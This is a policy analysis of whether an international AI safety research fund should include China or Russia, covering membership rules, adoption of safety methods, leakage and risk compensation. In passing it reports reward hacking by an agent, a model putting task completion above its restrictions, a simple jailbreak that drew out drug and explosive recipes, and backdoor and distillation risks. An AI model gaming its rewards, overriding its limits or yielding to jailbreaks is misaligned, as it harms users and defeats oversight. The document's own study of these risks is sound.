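Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* gives a reason to begin with a small group and admit others later. If 11 states each want a different limit on pollution and all of them vote on a single limit, the sixth-strictest preference wins, because five states want a stricter limit and five want a looser one. If only the five strictest states join, the third-strictest preference wins, so the limit is stricter. The founders can then admit the other states as those states become willing to accept a stricter limit.

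*Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan, 2004) argues that this conclusion depends on every member having to follow the same policy. If an agreement can set a different level for each member, a reluctant state can promise a small cut while keener ones still make large cuts, so excluding it only loses its contribution. Gilligan's examples include the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It came into force in 1989 with 29 states and the European Community as members, which together accounted for 82% of the world's consumption of those chemicals.

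Gilligan also cited the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which had 23 members when it was created in 1947 and soon admitted India, then one of the world's most protectionist countries. Later evidence on trade points the other way. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* used a statistical model of trade flows and found that both the GATT and its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO), had their largest effects when they had the fewest members, and that these effects shrank as more countries joined until they were no longer statistically significant. However, the later members may have differed from the early ones in other ways. Trade agreements can also withhold their benefits from outsiders, which a publisher of safety research cannot do.

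A research fund falls between the two models. Members can pay different amounts, as Gilligan's argument requires. If the fund charged everyone the same percentage of national income, a reluctant member could lower the rate for everyone. A fund also needs some common rules, such as what it will publish and who may see unpublished work, and a reluctant member can weaken these for everyone, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would expect. The fund could reduce this problem by letting groups of members pay for separate projects under separate rules.

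The bigger problem with starting small is the delay. A pollution treaty that begins without the largest polluter leaves most of the damage untouched until that country joins. In the worked example, half of the initial risk comes from the rival. Suppose the table's percentages are annual risks, and that a universal fund is 10% less effective than an allied fund if it admits the rival from the beginning, but just as effective if the allies first spend three years settling the rules. Waiting then raises the risk by 0.12 percentage points in each of the first three years and lowers it by 0.18 points in every year after that, so the total risk is the same either way after five years. The allies should admit the rival at once if the next three years are the most dangerous, but they should probably wait if the danger will last for decades.

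This calculation leaves out one risk of waiting, because it assumes that after three years the rival will still want to join and will be just as open to persuasion. That is less certain now that China has WAICO. Blomquist and colleagues, however, note that safety rules for nuclear power, aviation and food often began at national or regional level and became international later, and they think starting locally can also keep responsibility clear. But a country's early rules on food or air travel protected its own people even while other countries did nothing, which is less true of AI rules if an accident abroad could be catastrophic everywhere.

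### What a membership rule can reveal

Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal conjectured in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* that states restrict membership when cheating is a serious problem or when they are unsure what a candidate wants. They expected wider membership when the main difficulty is how to divide the gains. Each conjecture holds everything else constant, so they can conflict when a case has several of these problems at once, as a fund with China would.

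How much cheating matters depends on what the members share. Everyone can see whether China has paid its contribution, but not whether an official has passed on a confidential file. A fund that publishes everything could therefore admit members more freely than one that keeps secrets. Koremenos and colleagues note that agreements on technical standards tend to include many countries, because everyone gains when more countries take part. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that competitors cooperate on risk-management standards and risk evaluations, where wider participation may bring similar gains. It also recommends cooperation on certain verification mechanisms, but a state that wanted to hide something would have a reason to weaken those.

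Rivals may also worry about who gains more, even when both gain. If China and the United States were the only members, anything that helped China more would look like an American loss. If the fund also included Japan, Britain, India and Brazil, the comparison between any two members would matter less. This favours a broad fund over a bilateral one, although the two largest members might still compare themselves mainly with each other.

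Uncertainty about China's intentions is the strongest reason for conditions on entry. Koremenos and colleagues argue that membership signals a state's intentions only if joining requires the state to give something up. WTO candidates, for example, have to change their domestic economic rules. A safety fund could ask China to have its leading developers publish safety test results before China received a vote. A government that cared about safety would find this condition easier to accept than one that wanted only information or prestige, which might refuse.

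The WTO can set demanding conditions for membership because countries that stay out lose trade privileges. A safety fund has much less to offer if China can read its papers without joining, so China might refuse a demanding condition even if it cares about safety, because it doesn't think a vote is worth meeting it. Koremenos and colleagues also warn that states left outside an institution may evade or undermine its rules. The same condition would be a safer test for Russia, because if Russia refused, the fund would lose some money and expertise but would not leave out a country that builds frontier AI.

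## Would leaving China out keep safety research from being used there?

Supporters of including China argue mainly that it would lead to wider use of safety methods, because they expect Chinese AI developers not to use methods that China had no part in making. The companies' record so far gives this prediction only limited support.

Before a Chinese developer uses a new method, its engineers must learn of it, trust it and have the means to apply it, and the company must have a reason to spend the money and effort it requires. Keeping China out of a fund would reduce adoption only if it made at least one of these conditions less likely.

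### Learning of the method

Chinese researchers already learn of most Western safety methods by reading about them. The government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory runs OpenCompass, a widely used platform for testing models. The platform includes safety tests from other groups, according to IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*. Researchers at Oxford and OpenAI devised one of these tests, TruthfulQA, to measure how often a model repeats common falsehoods, and the laboratory could use it without joining any partnership.

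Chinese developers also study problems that Western laboratories described first. One is reward hacking, in which an AI agent finds a way to score well on a task without doing what its developers wanted. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* describes the best-known example, from 2016, in which an OpenAI agent trained to play a boat-racing game circled a lagoon hitting the same three targets for points instead of finishing the race. In June 2026 Alibaba's Qwen team published a paper on how to reward coding agents reliably, which concluded that reward hacking is an inevitable result of sustained training towards an imperfect goal.

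Researchers share some knowledge by working together. American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries, according to Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers, and has remained so. But a large majority of American safety research has no foreign co-author. The figures leave out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so they cannot show whether joint work has declined as the two governments have grown warier of each other.

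Scientists and companies also meet without a shared fund. In October 2026, a delegation from Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, briefed technical staff at OpenAI's headquarters (Maxwell, 2026, *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks*).

Membership would make little difference to China's access to methods that the fund publishes. It would matter more for unpublished results and for tacit knowledge, the know-how that papers don't fully convey.

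### The means to apply it

A growing number of people in China could put safety research to use. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) reported that Chinese institutions had produced nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier AI safety in the previous half-year. The 2025 edition put the monthly average at 26, according to ZDNet Korea's *말로만 끝내지 않는 中…AI 안전 논문 폭증에 연구그룹 '3배' 늘었다* (2025). The count then rose from about 36 in June 2025 to 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). This last comparison is between single months and may exaggerate the trend, but output has clearly grown since 2024.

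Most of the research groups are at universities, however, and a university paper does not show that any company has changed its product. A developer's use of a foreign method in its own models is stronger evidence. DeepSeek said in its December 2024 technical report on V3 that it had used constitutional AI, a method Anthropic had published two years earlier. In this method, a model judges answers against written principles, and its judgements guide training. Chinese developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, another method from Western laboratories, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer.

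Release practices have spread too. In 2019 OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages so it could watch for misuse. In September 2026 Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

These cases show that publication can be enough for safety research to be used in China, but the two training methods are unusual because they make a model more helpful as well as better behaved. That gives companies a commercial reason to use them. Bucknall and colleagues give human feedback as an example of safety research that also improves performance. Publication might not be enough for a method that only adds cost.

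Some Western safeguards do not suit Chinese products. OpenAI can watch how people use its models and close the accounts of those who misuse them. Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so they cannot do this when other people run the models on their own computers. Those people can also modify the models, and about 70% of the derivative models on Hugging Face start from a Chinese model, according to Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Chinese scientists on a fund's panels might push it to study safeguards that still work after a model is modified. An allied fund could study them too, since some American companies publish weights, but it might give the problem less attention.

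Membership could make the biggest difference by providing money. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* reports that independent safety work in China has almost no funding, and estimates that Western philanthropists give $250 million to $600 million a year to AI safety. Foreign charities cannot easily fill the gap, because a 2016 Chinese law requires them to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, under the supervision of the public-security authorities. Before the law, many Chinese non-profits received 80–90% of their funding from abroad. In the years after it, a similar share came from domestic sources.

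If the Chinese government joined the fund, the fund would probably find it easier to get permission to make grants in China. Those grants could support independent testers and young researchers, who now have few places to work. They would do less for Alibaba or Tencent, which can already afford safety engineers. Another obstacle is a shortage of computing power, which limits safety evaluation in China as well as model training, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026).

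### Trust in foreign work

Chinese officials have openly rejected some Western ideas about AI safety, mostly policies. After Dario Amodei called for slower AI development in September 2026, China's foreign ministry called the idea "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook", according to Lee's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026). Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China thinks Beijing takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that China's own progress is the problem.

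Chinese hostility to an AI slowdown is weak evidence that China would also be hostile to a technique for detecting when a model is deceiving its testers. A slowdown could leave China permanently behind the United States, but the technique would not.

Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, says in Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in how they frame and rank them. The main Chinese document, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), covers models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments, all familiar subjects in Western research. TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, wrote the framework with research institutes and companies under the guidance of the internet regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

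One difference that matters for a fund is that the framework lists supply cut-offs caused by some countries' export controls among the safety risks inherent in AI (OhmyNews, *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, 2026). An allied fund would get its money from some of the governments that impose those controls, so a Chinese company might hesitate to advertise that it used the fund's methods, even if its engineers thought well of them.

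The cases of adoption show only that foreign authorship is not always an obstacle. Companies seldom announce which methods they have rejected, so distrust could be more common than it looks. Comparing the adoption of similar methods with and without Chinese co-authors would provide better evidence.

Chinese authorship may matter more to regulators than to developers. Zhou Bowen runs Shanghai AI Laboratory, which accounts for about a tenth of the papers in Concordia's database, and chairs TC260's working group on AI safety standards. If his laboratory had helped develop a testing method, he would know its strengths and weaknesses when the group decided what to recommend. A grant to the laboratory could support such work without giving the Chinese government a vote in the fund. But the laboratory also builds its own models, so the fund would have to consider what else the laboratory might learn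 from the project.

### A reason to bear the cost

Developers in China know about safety testing but publish few results. SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine models had published results by launch day. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests covering all of cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control.

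The count may miss tests that companies ran privately, and it gives a minor release the same weight as a flagship model. SemiAnalysis also gave no comparable figure for American developers. Concordia's 2025 report counted companies instead, and the result was only somewhat better. Of 13 leading developers, nine had published technical reports and three had included specific safety results. None had published results on chemical or biological misuse, or on loss of control.

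Alibaba also left a known weakness unfixed. In 2025 its Qwen-3-Max model gave testers detailed recipes for drugs and explosives in response to a simple trick, according to China Media Project's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* People had used the same trick on ChatGPT three years earlier, and OpenAI had already blocked it. This was an informal test by commentators, and newer models may do better. Fangcun, a Chinese AI safety company, found DeepSeek's version 4.1 substantially safer than its predecessors and close to leading closed models in several areas, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*. The model still sometimes prioritized finishing a task over following its restrictions. Global Times is a state newspaper, and Fangcun has a business interest in safety testing, so the finding needs independent confirmation.

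None of this suggests that the companies neglected safety methods because foreigners had invented them. A simpler explanation is that tests use skilled staff and scarce chips, and can delay a launch while competitors go ahead. A company also harms its reputation if it publishes a bad result, and currently loses little if it publishes nothing.

Chinese law does not yet change that calculation much. Framework 3.0 recommends that developers check safety during training, but it is non-binding guidance, as The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* explains. The binding duties come mainly from rules for companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China. These rules can require security assessments before launch, and they allow regulators to inspect training data and algorithms. SemiAnalysis found that they mainly concern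 applications and their effects on users, and do not require developers to assess or publish the risks of a model's capabilities.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, signed voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance. They promised dedicated safety teams, data security and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. These promises do not require the companies to share their test results with anyone.

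Official priorities may explain some of the delay. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The think tank also found that most coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

Pressure on developers has since grown. In May 2026 three Chinese government bodies issued a policy on AI agents that requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. Officials have also begun to draft a mandatory national standard for agent safety. In October Concordia's newsletter reported that ByteDance had a new safety department and that Moonshot had curbed the use of its Kimi models for cyberattacks. It is hard to tell how much of the companies' action came from regulation and how much from that summer's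 attacks by AI agents.

American companies respond to similar pressure. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached. It also found that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and truly independent audits. These companies needed outside pressure even though much of the safety research came from their own country, and some of it from their own staff.

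Chinese regulation can also discourage good practice. Z.ai kept a public list of software vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had found. Colville reports that the company later removed the list and now says it will publish future findings through state databases. Membership in an international fund would not have changed China's rules on disclosing vulnerabilities.

The weakest step matters most, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose a developer has a 90% chance of learning of a method, an 80% chance of then being able to apply it, a 90% chance of trusting it and a 40% chance of having a reason to pay for its use. Multiplying these gives a 26% chance of adoption. If Chinese membership removed all distrust, that chance would rise only to 29%. Under the formula in the previous section, and ignoring leakage, admitting China would then be worthwhile only if it reduced the fund's effectiveness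 by no more than about 2%.

A Chinese law that raised the last figure from 40% to 80% would double adoption to 52%, whether or not China belonged to the fund. The best adoption argument for membership is therefore that it might help bring about such a law. If membership led Beijing to strengthen its rules enough to raise the last figure to 60%, adoption would reach 39%, and including China would be worthwhile as long as it made the fund no more than about 9% less effective. Membership could have this effect, because officials who help choose research may be more willing to require its use. But China began drafting its agent standard without belonging to any such fund.

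### Methods that both sides have to accept

Verification research is different because its purpose is to convince a doubtful government. One example is a device attached to AI chips that records how much computing power a company uses to train a model. If American engineers designed it alone, Chinese officials might suspect that it collected other information too, or that it failed to record some American training. They would have reason to refuse it even if it worked perfectly and cost nothing.

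Bucknall and colleagues agree with the Venice scientists that joint development would increase trust, and add that it could help make the methods compatible with each country's equipment. But joint work also gives each side a chance to cheat. An engineer could insert a hidden flaw, or backdoor, that later lets his government appear to comply with an agreement while breaking it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the methods in the open and paying large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw.

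Publishing a program's full code may give Chinese experts most of the access they need to look for flaws. Hardware is harder to check, because a published design does not prove that the chip in a data centre matches it. Both governments would need a way to inspect the actual devices, and perhaps a role in making them.

The arithmetic is also more favourable to inclusion. Suppose the four chances are the same as before, except that China has only a 20% chance of trusting a foreign verification method. The chance of adoption is then about 6%. If joint work raised the chance of trust to 80%, the chance of adoption would quadruple to 23%. Since such a method is useless unless both sides accept it, the fund could lose up to three quarters of its effectiveness and still do more good with China than without it, again ignoring leakage. But joint work might improve trust by much less than this, especially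 if either government thought the other was using it to gather information.

Common standards also need Chinese participation, because a Chinese test result can count in Europe only if both sides agree on what the test measures and who may carry it out. In March 2026 Zhou Bowen called for work on international recognition of evaluation results, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026). A shared definition of an AI incident would let countries compare their records. Experts could negotiate these standards without a pooled research budget, although a fund could pay for the experiments needed to settle technical disagreements.

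| Type of research | Main condition for adoption in China | Is publication enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods that also improve the product | Commercial benefit | Usually |
| Safeguards against misuse | Cost, regulation and suitability for open-weight models | Yes for knowledge of them, but not for their use |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | A requirement to run them and report the results | Yes, unless other countries are to accept the results |
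| Common standards and incident definitions | Agreement between the countries using them | No, China has to help write them |
| Verification methods | Confidence that the other side has not hidden a flaw | Rarely; China has to be able to examine and test them |

For now, only the rows on common standards and verification could apply to Russia, which has no developers near the frontier.

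## What could leak to a rival through a shared fund?

A fund that published all its research and offered nobody special access would give China or Russia very little they could not get anyway. The risk grows when members or grantees receive something the public does not, such as unpublished findings, regular contact with other researchers, computing power or access to models.

Only what a rival gains because of membership counts against including it. Suppose a rival has an 80% chance of obtaining a technique within a year without the fund, and an 85% chance as a member. Membership then adds five percentage points to the risk. Only this difference belongs in *L*, the harm from leakage in the worked example in the section on public goods.

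### What each channel would add

Money is probably the least worrying thing that could leak. A $2 million grant to a Chinese university would add little to the AI capabilities of a country whose companies already build models close to the frontier. The university might use the grant for salaries it would have paid anyway and spend its own money on something else, but this could free no more than $2 million. If China's institutions won no more in grants than China paid into the fund, China would make no net gain.

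Rivals can read published results whether or not they are members, so the fund has to deal with any danger in those results when it decides what to support and publish. Membership would give a rival only a short head start on these results and a vote, which it could use to push for projects likely to produce useful capabilities as well as safety.

Leaks of unpublished results would be more serious. The fund's files might describe a new way to bypass a model's safeguards, or a weakness the developer has not yet fixed. A rival could use either against American systems without having a frontier developer of its own, so this risk is as important for Russia as for China. The fund could reduce it by sending such findings straight to the affected company and keeping them out of the papers that board members see.

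People carry know-how that isn't written down. Bucknall and colleagues note that joint ventures with American firms significantly boosted China's technology industry. Their main example in AI software is Microsoft Research Asia, which Bill Gates set up in 1998. Its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. Other countries benefited too. In 2015 a team at the laboratory introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced AI research everywhere.

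A joint project would also pass on skills in both directions, though on a smaller scale. Many researchers of Chinese origin already work at American institutions, so the fund would expand an existing transfer of skills, especially through people who return to a Chinese laboratory when their project ends. Western governments had similar worries about the institutes they shared with the Soviet Union, including the risk of espionage.

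Computing power may be worth more to a Chinese laboratory than money, because American export controls limit its supply of advanced chips. The same chips can run a safety experiment or train a more capable model, but much safety research needs few of them. For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models through 56 benchmarks, or standard tests, using about 1,050 hours on Nvidia H200 chips. A server with eight of these chips could do that in less than six days, which is too little computing to train a frontier model.

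Experiments that train large models need far more chips than other experiments and are harder to tell apart from ordinary development. The fund could keep the chips in its own data centre, let grantees use them remotely, and record what the grantees run. Bucknall and colleagues point out that sharing a facility makes it easier to notice when a partner is making progress towards a dangerous capability.

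Access to models ranges from almost harmless to the most damaging kind of leak. A researcher who sends questions to a publicly available model sees only what any customer sees. Testing an unreleased model, or one with its safeguards switched off, reveals what the developer has achieved and what the model would do without them. If a grantee received a closed model's weights, a rival could copy them, remove the safeguards and run the model indefinitely, and the fund could not take the weights back.

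### Which kinds of research are safest to share?

Bucknall and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to answer this question. They identify four risks of cooperating with a rival on AI safety:

- The research could advance the global frontier, making the most capable AI systems more capable still. A state might object because it wanted to be the only one to benefit, or because it thought the capability too dangerous for anyone.
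- It could advance the rival in particular, for example by giving it knowledge or equipment that the leading country already has.
- It could expose sensitive information about something other than AI. A study of how AI might attack a country's power grid, for instance, could require detailed knowledge of that grid.
- It could give a partner openings for sabotage, such as a chance to hide a backdoor in shared software or to misuse shared computers.

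If the fund publishes its results, the danger of advancing the global frontier is much the same with or without China. The other three dangers depend more on who takes part. Bucknall and colleagues rated all four in each of four research areas.

| Research area | Advances the global frontier | Advances the rival in particular | Exposes sensitive information | Gives openings for sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
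| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification should leak relatively little because it usually checks a claim someone has already made. A verifier might be given a model and a dataset and asked to confirm that the developer trained the model on that data. Finding out from scratch what data the developer used would reveal much more. The two sides can also agree in advance on what a method will be able to see. For example, the Open Skies Treaty let countries fly over each other's territory to observe military activity, but the aircraft could carry only certified sensors with a fixed resolution.

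Verification can expose sensitive information. Designing a monitoring device for a chip may require close knowledge of the chip, and an inspector who visits a data centre to count processors may also learn how its security works. Some proposed devices avoid part of this problem because they don't depend on the details of the chip they monitor.

Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a common way to report AI incidents or a standard for protecting model weights. They mostly record what experts on both sides already know, and negotiators don't need access to an AI system to agree on them. The remaining danger is political, since countries sometimes use technical standards to favour their own companies. Bucknall and colleagues think China has done this, but only occasionally.

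Shared infrastructure, meaning computers and software, is riskier because people can use it for many purposes and because connecting it to a country's existing systems may reveal how those systems work. Evaluations, which measure what a model can do or how it behaves, vary widely in risk. Rivals could work together on a test for false or biased answers without revealing much, but a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons could reveal much more.

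These ratings are based on the authors' judgement rather than on measurements. They do not claim their list of risks is complete, and they did not investigate how much good cooperation in each area would do. One author, Yoshua Bengio, took part in the Venice meeting that called for shared funds, so a sceptic might rate the same risks higher. A single rating also hides differences within a field. It would be a mistake to add the ratings up, because one serious leak in an area rated "moderate" could outweigh the benefits of a dozen harmless projects.

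Even so, the reasoning about verification and protocols is persuasive, because it rests on what the work involves and requires little trust in China. Chinese participation would also help adoption most in these two areas. A fund that admitted China only to these areas would get much of the benefit of China's membership at a fairly low risk of leakage.

### When safety research makes AI more capable

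A capability externality is an improvement in an AI system's abilities that comes as a by-product of safety research. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Chinese developers already use. Developers train one model to predict which answers people will prefer, then train the AI system itself to produce answers that this model scores highly. People prefer clever and useful answers as well as polite and harmless ones, so the training rewards both.

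If a shared fund had paid for this method, it would have helped every member build better products. A government that wanted to keep its lead might have regretted that, even if it welcomed the safety gains.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how common this overlap is. They gave each of dozens of language models a single capability score, based on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, and checked whether models with higher scores also did better on safety benchmarks. A correlation of 100% would mean that the two rankings were identical, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to score worse on safety.

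| What the safety benchmark measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 81% |
| Giving answers that suit human preferences (MT-Bench) | 79% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31% |
| Not simply repeating the user's own opinion | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for cyberattacks | −86% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

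The capability tests correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, so the top two safety benchmarks in the table correlated with capability tests about as strongly as those tests did with each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to general capability. They warned that researchers have an incentive to describe capability work as safety work when they apply for grants. A well-funded international programme would strengthen that incentive in every member country.

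These figures compare finished models from 2024. More capable models usually scored better on TruthfulQA, but this does not show that a technique for improving a model's TruthfulQA score would make it more capable in other ways. The figures are a reason to look closely at a project, but a board cannot use them to estimate how much capability the project would create.

More recent work supports the general warning, but with exceptions. Desai and colleagues found in September 2026 that benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability benchmarks than to each other. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the relationship with capability was negative. Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, and of whether it refuses harmless ones, were not closely related to capability. The pattern was similar for models released before and after October 2024,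 so it does not seem to be limited to older systems.

How a test is scored can matter as much as its subject. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, a test in which a model reads records of what AI agents did and decides which were unsafe. The test's main score had a correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation fell to 0.16 when the score counted only how often a model correctly cleared a harmless record. This was exploratory work on 20 models, and small samples can mislead. In the same study, a strong trade-off between two safety tests appeared among seven models but vanished among 18.

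*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that eight safety benchmarks, run on 134 models, measured three distinct abilities. A fund therefore can't use a single number to judge whether a project is "really" about safety. Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who designs a new safety test report how closely its scores track capability. A fund could make this a condition of its grants and require results from many models. This would be worth doing even in a fund without China, because any capability gains from published safety work spread to everyone.

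### The hardest case: biological and cyber tests

The table from Ren and colleagues also shows why research can be unsafe to share even when it is only weakly linked to general progress. Removing knowledge of biological weapons from a model has little to do with making the model more capable. But the researchers have to know which knowledge to remove, and a precise list of it would help someone trying to build a weapon.

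Tests for dangerous capabilities have the same problem. Specialists test whether a model could help with a biological attack by writing questions about the hardest steps. A good set of questions and answers is partly a guide to those steps. Tests of cyber capability may use unpatched software flaws or knowledge of how a country protects its networks.

The testers also need to know the most a model can do, so they look for ways to draw out its best performance. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks and was later built into some products. A rival that learned a better technique of this kind could apply it directly to its own models. A government that wanted to develop the dangerous capability could also use the test scores to track its progress.

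China and Russia have weapons scientists and hackers of their own, so they would learn less from a shared test than a terrorist group would. They could still gain a lot if the test contained something their specialists had missed. The fund would struggle to estimate how much, because neither side will tell the other what it already knows.

Chinese practice has its largest gaps in dangerous-capability testing, so the research that Chinese companies most need to adopt includes some of the riskiest for a fund to share in full.

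A fund could avoid this by sharing test methods and keeping the contents secret. It could publish advice on how many specialists a biological test needs, how to choose a comparison group and how to report the results, and each country could then write its own questions. Bucknall and colleagues report that early trials suggest a secure computing environment can run a test on a model while keeping the test data private. Including Russia would carry a similar risk for much less benefit, because it has no frontier developers to adopt the tests.

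### What leaks without a fund

If the US government is right, Chinese companies already gain capabilities from American ones without any shared research programme. On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by distillation. In distillation, a company asks a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This saves the company much of the cost of developing the same abilities itself, though it does not obtain the original model's weights.

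The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens, which are short pieces of text, since at least late 2024. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) describes some of the alleged methods, such as sending requests by several routes to get around restrictions and buying premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share.

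American companies had made similar claims earlier in the year. In February, Anthropic said that Chinese laboratories had generated 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, as Lawfare reports. Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, no more than a busy programmer might make in a few weeks. In an April memo, the White House accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of the same practice.

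China's commerce ministry called the September accusations groundless. It added that distillation is common practice among AI companies worldwide, including American ones, and accused Washington of seeking a monopoly. The foreign ministry credited China's progress to the country's own scientific work. The two governments thus disagree about both what these companies did and whether distillation is wrong.

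The public evidence has gaps. The agencies said only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the copying, and they work for one of the competing governments. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not show how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector overall. But several American companies and three agencies have described the same practice in some detail, and China's commerce ministry defends distillation as normal, so it would be unwise to plan a fund as if it did not happen.

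Opponents of Chinese membership can take the accusations as evidence of intent. Companies that opened thousands of false accounts to extract capabilities would probably use a research partnership for the same purpose. The capabilities they gained might also reach the Chinese military. *US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’ copying of AI technology* (Rozen and Vicens, 2026) cites an earlier Reuters report that Chinese military researchers had used the outputs of leading American models to train their own systems.

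Supporters can reply that none of this happened through a fund. The companies allegedly used the same kind of accounts as paying customers, and refusing China a seat on a grant board would not have closed any of them. American developers can make distillation harder by checking who their customers are and watching for suspicious patterns, whether or not China belongs to the fund.

Both readings are reasonable, but they apply to different membership rights. Evidence of intent is a strong reason to keep Chinese grantees away from unreleased models, closed weights and techniques for improving performance, but a much weaker reason to refuse China's money or keep its scientists out of open work on incident reporting. Distillation is also more limited than other leaks would be, because it helps a company imitate a stronger model, whereas an unpublished training method might help it build a better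 one.

Even ordinary research access would need care, because a developer could not always tell a large safety test from an attempt to copy the model by the number of questions alone. Desai and colleagues used up to 1,000 questions from each of their 56 benchmarks, so a full run could put up to 56,000 questions to one model. Google has described a distillation attack that used 100,000. A fund could avoid the problem by running the tests itself and giving grantees only the scores, unless their research required the full answers.

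None of the six accused companies is Russian, so the episode isn't evidence about what Russia would do as a member. But excluding Russia might protect little, because several of the accused companies publish their models' weights. If they did copy American capabilities, anyone in Russia can already download some of the results.

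## Does giving a rival safety knowledge make both sides safer?

Sharing safety knowledge could increase the danger even if nothing else leaked with it, because people sometimes take more risks when a technology becomes safer. Researchers call this risk compensation.

Suppose a rival is deciding whether to let an AI system control its electricity grid. There is a 30% chance that it will and, if it does, a 10% chance of a serious accident, so the overall risk is 3%. Shared safety research then halves the accident risk to 5%, which makes the rival's officials like the system much better and raises the chance that they use it to 80%. The overall risk is now 4%, even though the system itself is safer.

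Halving the accident risk makes both sides safer unless it more than doubles the chance that the rival deploys the system, so the break-even chance of deployment in this example is 60%. If the rival were at least 50% likely to deploy the system anyway, that chance could not more than double, so sharing could not increase the overall risk. The answer therefore depends largely on how likely the rival would be to deploy the system without help.

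The worked example in the section on public goods assumed that adopting safety research would not change how often the rival ran dangerous systems. The rival's risk was 1.50% with an allied fund and 1.20% with an equally effective universal fund, which made the rival more likely to adopt the research. If adoption also led the rival to run dangerous systems one and a half times as often, its risk would be 1.75% with an allied fund and 1.60% with a universal one, so including it would still help. If adoption led the rival to run them two and a half times as often, its risk would be 2.25% with an allied fund and 2.40% with a universal one, so including it would raise its risk.

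Risk compensation is a reason to exclude China only to the extent that membership makes China use more of the research. China can read published results anyway, and American companies might also take more risks after reading them. Much of the worry is therefore about which research the fund supports rather than who belongs to it.

### When safer technology makes a race more dangerous

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing for a decisive military or political advantage. Each state's knowledge of a new technology is at level 1, 2 or 3, and has a fixed chance of moving up a level in every round. Both states then choose at the same time whether to wait or deploy. A state at level 2 can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or a weaker version that it understands better.

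Deploying the powerful version improves a state's chance of winning but raises the chance of a disaster that would hurt both sides. At level 3 the technology is completely safe and always works, so a state has a good reason to wait, though the other state may win first.

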